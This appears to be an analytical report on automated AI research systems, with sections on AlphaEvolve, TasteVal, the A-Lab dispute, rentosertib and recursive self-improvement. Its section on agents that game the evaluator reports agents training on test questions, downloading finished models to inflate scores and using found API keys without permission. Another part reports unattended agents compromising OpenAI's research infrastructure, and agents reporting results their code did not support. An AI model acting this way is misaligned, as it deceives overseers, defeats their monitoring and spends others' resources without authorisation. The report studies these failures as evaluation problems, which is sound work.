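Two smaller AlphaEvolve results also fall within Discovery Loop's first fields. AlphaEvolve made one version of the transformer's attention step 32% faster on graphics chips. It also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google included the change in an upcoming chip, but other design software had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve probably made little difference to the finished chip.

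### The mathematical problems

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving compounds for large matrices, because software can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and apply the method at every level. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all.

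Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, most of which involve finding the best possible example of something. It matched the best known answer in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. In one, it arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

These mathematical problems are well suited to an automated loop because a computer can check each answer exactly, so no score is due to luck. Machine-learning experiments are much noisier, so AlphaEvolve's successes in mathematics are better evidence that a language model can propose useful programs than that the loop can tell a real improvement in training from noise.

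### The work left to people

People chose every problem AlphaEvolve worked on, wrote every evaluator and supplied every starting program. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to state them. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. Engineers checked the changes to the attention code and the TPU circuit before accepting them.

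This work can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and describes them working for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when the system exploited the gap or returned something useless.

It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. In DeepMind's tests on two tasks, results got worse when AlphaEvolve always started from the original program instead of building on its earlier programs. But in tests by Gideoni, Risi and Gal, simpler methods often matched a similar open-source system. Evolution may need longer runs than theirs to show an advantage.

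### Newer systems

AlphaEvolve's published results date from 2025, and it used Gemini 2.0 models, which are far behind those of December 2026. Other companies soon built similar systems. Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for several kinds of AI chip. It made production software 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025). An open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems (*CodeEvolve*, 2025).

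In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* addressed the more fundamental question of how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow as they get larger. AlphaEvolve edited a program that took about five hours on one chip to produce each new bound on that growth. The researchers then checked the final bound in exact arithmetic to guard against rounding errors.

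General-purpose agents can now also improve scientific software. Claude Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to modify each of 100 working programs, and its version beat the experts' version on 86 of them in hidden tests, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

### TasteVal

AlphaEvolve can test and discard thousands of bad programs when each test takes little time and compute. Choosing the right experiment matters more when each one takes hours on an expensive chip. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make this choice compared with human experts.

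Researchers often call this skill taste. It includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. TasteVal sets the problem and tests the other two parts. Its eight open-ended tasks cover subjects such as choosing training text, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist malicious instructions.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published an example. The researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally in the score. A simple first experiment would be to give each language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. Later experiments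 could test whether this repetition helps, or which web pages to leave out.

In each run, the model under test proposes one experiment at a time in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so that a model can't win just because it programs better. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, within 120 hours overall. The model receives its score on one set of data, but its final result comes from a second set whose scores are hidden from it.

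For the human comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts used the same coding agent and budget as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. This is a demanding standard because each model's result is an average of six runs per task, not its best run.

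### What 2.3 times as efficient means

TasteVal measures efficiency as the computing time an expert needs to reach a score, divided by the time a model needs to reach it. If the expert's best result took 40 hours and a model matched it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. If the model falls short of the expert's best result, TasteVal compares how long each took to reach the model's final score.

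| Model | Efficiency compared with the best expert | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

An efficiency of 2.3 means doing in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and their results vary greatly. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight, so their figures are based on seven.

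The best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The two trends are compatible because research usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises to 0.95 after 20 hours and reaches 1 only after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1 after 20 hours, so TasteVal counts it as twice as efficient, although it finishes with a score of only 1.05. The three-month doubling therefore measures how quickly models are reducing the time needed to match experts, and it greatly overstates how quickly their discoveries are improving.

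The models are also much cheaper. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run. A company could spend the difference on more runs or longer reasoning.

### What the test leaves out

The tasks are small and easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. But leading laboratories train models on thousands of chips, run many experiments at once and often lack a good measure of progress. To see how much the clear scores helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt these harder versions, and they might have slowed down just as much.

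Separating the coding from the research probably made little difference. When Opus 4.8 did both, its efficiency was 0.80, almost the same as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas, using an AI model to sort 540 of the models' final submissions. The weaker ones mostly adjusted the settings of known methods, while the stronger ones mostly combined several known methods. None of these submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts'. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

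A more practical weakness is that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from new random starting values, so it could mistake luck for an improvement. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. A company that runs thousands of experiments can't leave this to the agent's judgment, but it can program the loop to rerun every promising experiment automatically.

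The test also doesn't measure the ability to choose a problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

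### Agents that game the evaluator

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents the whole job of turning a base model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant, with ten hours on one H100. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% on the tests, compared with 51.1% for the official assistants made from such models. The official developers had far more time and computing power, but in one case an agent beat them, scoring 89% on a test of using software tools. The study dates from March, so newer agents would probably do better.

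Some agents cheated by training the model on the test questions or by downloading a finished assistant instead of training one. Downloading an assistant could more than double the best honest result in minutes, so a system that only pursues a score has a strong incentive to do it. Some agents also found API keys, the passwords that give programs access to paid services, and used them without permission to generate training data. This unauthorized use is worse than a false score because someone else may have to pay for it.

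PostTrainBench's set-up made cheating easy. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study that plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, notes that PostTrainBench gave its agents a file that scored their models on the actual test. Several of PostTrainBench's rules also look like responses to tricks that agents had tried earlier.

TasteVal guarded better against cheating. It hid the final test from the model, used other AI models to monitor the messages between researcher and coder, and examined each run afterwards. Its auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of the four latest models it names. However, the auditor was an AI model based on Opus 5.5, and people checked only the submissions it flagged, so it may have missed some cheating. The two studies also can't show whether the improvement came from newer models, rules that were easier to follow or tighter security.

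*rTaste* (2026), which lets agents choose what to test after reading a paper, cites studies in which agents doing research from start to finish often failed to complete experiments or reported results that their code did not support. A fabricated result would be particularly harmful in Discovery Loop's plan because other agents would design their next experiments around it.

### Small improvements and long projects

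Even honest agents may run out of good ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It estimated the budget above which people give better value than agents. Agents make the easy improvements more cheaply, but beyond that budget the remaining improvements are so hard that it is cheaper to pay people.

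Some of the models METR tested reached this point at a few thousand dollars, according to The Decoder. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, so agents were competitive for only a small part of it. METR did not test Opus 5 or anything later, and TasteVal's results suggest that the limit has risen since. The study still shows why a good result after 40 hours doesn't guarantee one after a year.

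### Research inside the large laboratories

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

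But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a lot.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that unattended agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Discovery Loop wants to run thousands of experiments with little supervision, and a similar incident could stop all of them at once.

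METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much AI speeds up research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They measured improvement by combining scores on many tests with clear answers.

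Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but readers can't check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Globaia, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its own.

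Even if Dean's claim of tenfold productivity per person is accurate, Discovery Loop's overall progress could speed up by much less. A researcher with good agents might run ten times as many experiments, but a laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, large training runs and human decisions. Anthropic has some of the best agents in the world, and its overall pace has probably about doubled.

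### Competing with larger laboratories

The method works for problems with a good evaluator, but it isn't exclusive to Discovery Loop. AlphaEvolve's design is public, and free versions exist. Google Cloud, Discovery Loop's main computing supplier, already sells AlphaEvolve to businesses, and Discovery Loop might want to sell a similar product.

Better experiments alone won't close the gap in computing power. An agent that doubles the value of each hour on a chip would do the same for a laboratory with a hundred times as many chips. Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers $276.2 billion, which is 230 times Discovery Loop's seed round, although that spending is spread over several years.

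The gap matters less for small experiments. At $3 an hour, the computing for a 40-hour TasteVal run would cost $120. With 10,000 chips, Discovery Loop could work on 10,000 such projects at once. It would be at a much greater disadvantage when testing the best ideas on large models.

Large laboratories can also use their strongest models before anyone else. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a laboratory that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it could be twice as efficient as a company waiting for the public version. Discovery Loop could train its own models instead of relying on public releases, but it would have to spend much of its money to do so.

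However, the company can afford plenty of help from agents. If all 43 staff used $7,000 worth of AI on each of 250 working days, the bill would be about $75 million a year, or 6% of the seed round. More thinking time may also lead to better experiments. In one TasteVal comparison, making Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results raised its estimated efficiency by 38% and cost 53% more, although the efficiency gain could have been due to chance.

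Discovery Loop's best opportunity may be the work that agents still do badly, such as choosing worthwhile problems and building evaluators that are hard to fool. The founders have decades of experience with both, and a small company could apply that experience to engineering problems that the large laboratories consider too specialised. Those laboratories also employ excellent researchers, so Discovery Loop would have an advantage only where it picked its problems well or learned something from its customers that rivals could not easily find out.

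## Materials and medicines: automated research outside the computer

The experiments in AlphaEvolve and TasteVal all ran on computers, but Discovery Loop's later targets, such as medicines and solar energy, need tests with furnaces, living cells and eventually patients. A robotic laboratory in California and Insilico Medicine's development of a lung drug are well-documented attempts to automate parts of such research.

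### How the A-Lab makes a compound

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Computers can predict stable compounds much faster than chemists can make them, and Gerbrand Ceder's group built the laboratory to narrow that gap. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of continuous work in which the A-Lab tried to make 57 predicted compounds.

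For each target, a model trained on published recipes searched for similar known compounds and suggested up to five recipes. A second model set the temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the cooled product and put it in an X-ray machine. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared the pattern with the one calculated for the target and estimated how much of the powder was the right compound, with anything over half counted as a success.

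If none of the recipes succeeded, another algorithm designed new ones. It assumes that powders usually react two at a time, so the ingredients form intermediate compounds on the way to the target. Some intermediates are so stable that the reaction stalls. For one target, a calcium iron phosphate, the last step of the first route released only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom. The algorithm found a route whose last step released 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. The A-Lab also recorded the reactions it observed so that it could skip recipes that would lead to the same intermediates, which ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target.

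The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and made 36 of the 57 compounds. Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36, and only six needed the algorithm that learned from failures.

Slow reactions caused 11 of the failures. The researchers made two of the failed compounds by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, standard techniques that the A-Lab's algorithm could not yet select.

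### The dispute over the A-Lab's compounds

The paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 successes from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the results on social media, then wrote a detailed critique with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton. In that critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined 43 products, presumably the 41 successes and the two that people had rescued by hand, and concluded that none was a new material.

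Their main objection concerns disorder. A calculation might predict a crystal in which iron and chromium atoms occupy separate positions in a fixed pattern, but in a furnace the two metals may share the same positions at random. The product then contains the right elements in the right proportions but may be a mixture that chemists described decades ago. Software that considers only ordered crystals can mistake it for the predicted compound. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened with two-thirds of the claimed successes.

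They also found that software could not yet interpret X-ray patterns reliably. Palgrave told VentureBeat that some of the A-Lab's fitted models were "completely different to the data". Latturner, another chemist, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can account for atoms sharing positions, a knowledgeable person will have to check what the laboratory has made.

Ceder replied in December 2023 with additional data supporting the results. According to Chemistry in Australia, he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration of robotics, but the paper also claimed the discovery of new materials.

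In a later *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. The paper's title now says "inorganic" instead of "novel", and the success rate has fallen from 71% to 63%.

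Part of the disagreement remains because Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if the product is partly disordered, while Leeman and colleagues treat many such products as different, known materials. The two groups can therefore agree on what a product contains and still disagree about whether the A-Lab succeeded. Reviewers checked the new analysis, so the robots probably did make most of their targets in the looser sense, but the claim that they discovered new materials has not held up.

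In an automated loop, misidentifying a product is worse than overstating its novelty. The A-Lab uses its record of past reactions to choose later recipes, so one misread X-ray pattern could make it skip a recipe that would have worked.

Users of MatterGen, Microsoft's system for designing materials, also made a mistake because of disorder. A supposedly new compound it generated matched a disordered material first described in 1971, which was in MatterGen's training data.

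### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars and stiffens the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Approved drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI both to choose TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as a target and to design rentosertib, the drug that blocks it.

Insilico's target-finding software combined biological data from scarred tissue with research papers and patents, and ranked the proteins a drug might block. TNIK came top of one ranking. A second program then generated and refined possible molecules. Insilico says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in a typical project, whereas conventional projects often need thousands.

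The table shows where the time went. The dates before 2023 are approximate.

| Stage | Dates | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | Mid-2019 to early 2021 | About 18 months instead of the usual 2.5 to 4 years |
| Animal safety tests and first trials in people | 2021 to 2023 | No clear saving |
| Phase 2a trial | 2023 to 2024 | Each patient still took the drug for 12 weeks |
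| Analysis and preparation for Phase 3 | 2024 to September 2026 | No clear saving |
| Phase 3 trial and approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030, if all goes well | Each patient must still take the drug for 52 weeks |

The usual 2.5 to 4 years is Insilico's own figure. If it is right, AI saved between one and two and a half years on a project that will take ten or eleven, a reduction of roughly 8% to 20%. That is valuable to patients with a fatal disease, but the remaining steps would still take about nine years even if AI had found the target and designed the drug in a day.

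Insilico saved more time by going straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3 in China, without the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes between them, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Any company with promising early results could try this, so the saving doesn't show that AI speeds up trials. Insilico also has to answer questions in Phase 3 that it might have answered more cheaply in Phase 2b.

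The Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received which treatment. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20.3 millilitres less. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* calls this the first promising Phase 2a result for a drug whose target and design both came from AI.

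But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Ziritaxestat, from the Belgian company Galapagos, had also done well in a 12-week trial, with 23 patients. Average lung capacity rose by 8 millilitres in patients on the drug and fell by 87 in those on the placebo. Galapagos stopped its Phase 3 trials in 2021 because the benefits no longer seemed to justify the risks.

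Insilico announced its Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and dosed the first patient on 9 September. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment two years after the first one starts, and the analysis and the regulator's review will follow. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that rentosertib would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat standard treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). More computing power would not shorten the trial much, because it has to observe each patient for a year.

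### What a thousandfold speed-up is worth

Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It applies to any project in which only some of the work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (unchanged share + accelerated share ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose AI makes 90% of a project's time a thousand times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged:

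1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 0.1009 = 9.9

If the project used to take ten years, nine of them shrink to just over three days, but the tenth still takes a year. Making the fast part a million times faster would save only three more days. Halving the slow part, to six months, would make the project almost 20 times as fast as it was originally.

A much larger part of drug development is slow. If discovery were instant and the rest of the project followed rentosertib's timetable, the whole project would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as a conventional one.

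Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could raise research output across whole fields. In the most ambitious scenario, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports, AI does all the non-physical work while research budgets stay the same. Output then rises 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

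If 40% of the work takes as long as before, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 2.5 times. Anthropic's higher figure may reflect its focus on output per dollar, since junior staff do much of the physical work and cost less than senior scientists. Even if nearly everyone uses the AI available in 2026, the model gives much smaller gains of 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. None of these figures is a measured gain. The model also leaves out some of the cost of equipment and materials, which matters most in laboratory science.

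### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists report early signs of this limit. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

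Checking the AI's work uses up some of the saved time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter would be nearly two hours. Codreanu tells Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that checking a prediction properly in a physical science can mean running the experiment. He does not expect this work to disappear as models improve, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of the scientific method.

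The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. People also often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. However, Google has no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlogs, and backlogs are to be expected when ideas become easier to generate but no easier to test.

Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten promising experiments a month and had time to run all ten. With AI it thinks of 20, but it can still run only ten. After a year it has 120 untested ideas and has made no more discoveries than it would have without AI, unless AI also helped it choose better experiments.

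The survey did not measure the quality of the untested ideas. Codreanu thinks many are worth considering, but a backlog could also consist of mediocre ideas. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so some of the extra ideas may be small variations on known work.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Discovery Loop would face the same question. If it ran thousands of simulated experiments on new battery materials, it might find hundreds of promising candidates. At the A-Lab's average of six recipes per target, testing 300 candidates would take about three months. That is manageable for powders, but testing that many medicines would be impossible if each needed a year-long trial.

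### How the slow part could shrink

The calculation with 90% and 10% assumes that the slow part stays the same, but AI may also reduce the number of slow experiments or make each one more useful. If one in ten of the laboratory's ideas is right, ten experiments a month produce one discovery on average. If AI can rank the ideas so that three of its top ten are right, the laboratory makes three times as many discoveries without buying any equipment. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help score ideas for feasibility, novelty and expected value, though people would still have to decide how to weigh these criteria.

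Better choices could matter most in medicine, where about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no trial became shorter. This is a stronger argument for AI in drug development than the months AI saves in design. Rentosertib can't show whether AI raises the success rate, because it is only one drug.

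Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts many protein structures well enough that biologists no longer need to spend months measuring them. But it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and few fields have such a collection. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that the data to train simulations of larger and more complex experiments is hard to find.

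Robotic laboratories can help supply data on failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish these failures, so models trained on papers learn little about what doesn't work. The A-Lab recorded about 250 failed recipes in 17 days. Periodic Labs, a San Francisco company, is building its business partly on this kind of data. William Fedus, a former research leader at OpenAI, founded it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the A-Lab paper. They announced a $300 million seed round in September 2025, and Dean was among the investors. The company wants AI to plan experiments and robots to carry them out, and it wants to train its next models on the results. One of its first goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than today's.

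Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar plan that also covers biology. By October 2025 it had raised $550 million, including a $200 million seed round. When it launched publicly in March 2025, Lila said its system had already produced new antibodies and materials for capturing carbon dioxide, in months instead of years.

Buying more robots lets a company test more materials at once, but it does not speed up a chemical reaction or a patient's recovery. Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be extremely expensive and still mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. This favours companies that start with materials. If Lila published the recipe for a new carbon-capture material, an outside laboratory could make it and measure how much carbon dioxide it absorbs within weeks. One of Lila's antibodies would need years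 of trials to show whether it helped patients.

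## Recursive Superintelligence and the debate over self-improving AI

Discovery Loop's first experiments are on its own models and software. Each success could give the company better AI for the next experiments, which is the idea behind recursive self-improvement. The New York Times described the company's aim as AI that improves itself with little or no human help.

Discovery Loop is more guarded about self-improvement. It says on its launch website that it will "rapidly optimize our own technology stack" before it turns to other fields, but it does not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" there. Dean said in November that endless acceleration of this kind was unrealistic. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, plans to begin in the same way but uses the word "recursive" in its name.

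### What Recursive has built

Richard Socher, former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, runs Recursive. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by Google's venture capital arm GV, names seven other founders. They include Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London and former principal scientist at Google DeepMind; Alexey Dosovitskiy, who led the Google research that adapted the transformer to images; and Jeff Clune, who studies programs that keep producing new ideas instead of settling on one solution.

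The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* cites a *Financial Times* report from the spring that the company, then four months old, had raised at least $500 million at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion and might raise as much as $1 billion. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported in May that the final figures were $650 million and $4.65 billion. The $4.65 billion equals the earlier $4 billion valuation plus the $650 million raised, so it is almost certainly post-money, and the investors bought about 14% of the company. GV, Alphabet's venture arm, and Greycroft led the round, and Nvidia and AMD joined it. Alphabet therefore has a stake in both Recursive and Discovery Loop.

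Like Discovery Loop, Recursive wants to automate AI research first and other sciences later, but it gives a different reason. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Rocktäschel borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or use it.

GV describes Recursive's approach as open-ended and inspired by biological and cultural evolution. Clune helped build an early system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. It began with one coding agent that rewrote its own code. The system tested each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive, so later versions could branch from any earlier one, not just the best. The agents' success rate on a standard set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. But the system changed only the program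 around the agents' language model, and full recursive self-improvement would have to improve the model too.

Recursive's own system came closer to that by working on how models are trained. The table shows the results from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Prediction error of a small language model trained on a fixed budget (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
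| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds needed to train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average speed score of 235 kernels, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

On NanoChat, Recursive's method reached the previous error level about 1.3 times as fast, a large gain. It improved the speedrun by less than 3%, but people had been competing on that benchmark for two years and had already cut the training time from 45 minutes. All three benchmarks can be scored quickly and clearly, which suits an automated loop.

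In October, Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. It has 40 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them at a time. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a few people and their agents built it from scratch in less than four months. It scores higher than other models of the same type and size on several coding tests and is more than five times as fast as models of a different type that code about as well.

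The company's research system, the Eureka Machine, "helped develop nearly every part" of the software and methods used to build Flint. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, calls Flint a first step towards the company's goal of "recursively self-improving superintelligence". Flint is a real product, but "helped develop" could mean anything from designing the training method to tidying the code. The process becomes recursive only if Flint, or something learned while building it, makes the Eureka Machine better at research.

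Even so, outsiders can test Flint on their own computers, while Discovery Loop, which is several months younger, doesn't yet have anything they can test that way. Socher also makes much bolder claims than Dean. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, he calls AI that "recursively improves itself" the clearest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

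### How the gains could compound

Socher's hope depends on three premises: AI can do the research, better AI does it faster, and the growing difficulty of each further gain does not cancel out the speedup.

AlphaEvolve and TasteVal showed that AI can already do much of the research when a program can score the result. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August that people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing.

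There is also evidence that better AI speeds up the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which broadly supports this. But a single increase in speed does not establish compounding, in which each increase causes the next.

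Whether that happens depends on the third premise, which researchers usually express in terms of software efficiency, or how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and slows if the gain is smaller than a doubling.

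Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. In a favourable case, each doubling of total research effort yields two doublings of efficiency. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41 times as much work as the last (the square root of 2), but twice as many AI researchers are doing it:

12 months × 1.41 ÷ 2 = 8.5 months

In an unfavourable case, each doubling of effort yields only half a doubling of efficiency. The next doubling then takes four times as much work:

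12 months × 4 ÷ 2 = 24 months

| Doubling of efficiency | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 192 months |

Software becomes 32 times as efficient in under three years in the favourable case, and in 31 years in the unfavourable one. The favourable case can't continue forever, because no program can be infinitely efficient, but a lot could change before it reaches a limit.

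The real value is uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, progress accelerates gradually. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 10.7, and software would have to become 64 times as efficient before the doubling time fell to six months. The range extends well below 1, so the estimate is also compatible with progress that slows down.

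METR's 2026 figure doesn't settle the matter, since better tools could double the pace of research once even if every further gain became much harder. The history of the speedrun shows how quickly gains can become harder on one narrow problem. In a whole field, though, researchers can switch to a new problem when gains on the old one stop.

### Whether chips are the real limit

The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Critics object that experiments need computing power, and better software does not add chips. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and each useful experiment takes 100 of them for a day. It can finish 100 experiments a day whether it has 100 agents or 100,000. More agents would help only by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them with less computing power.

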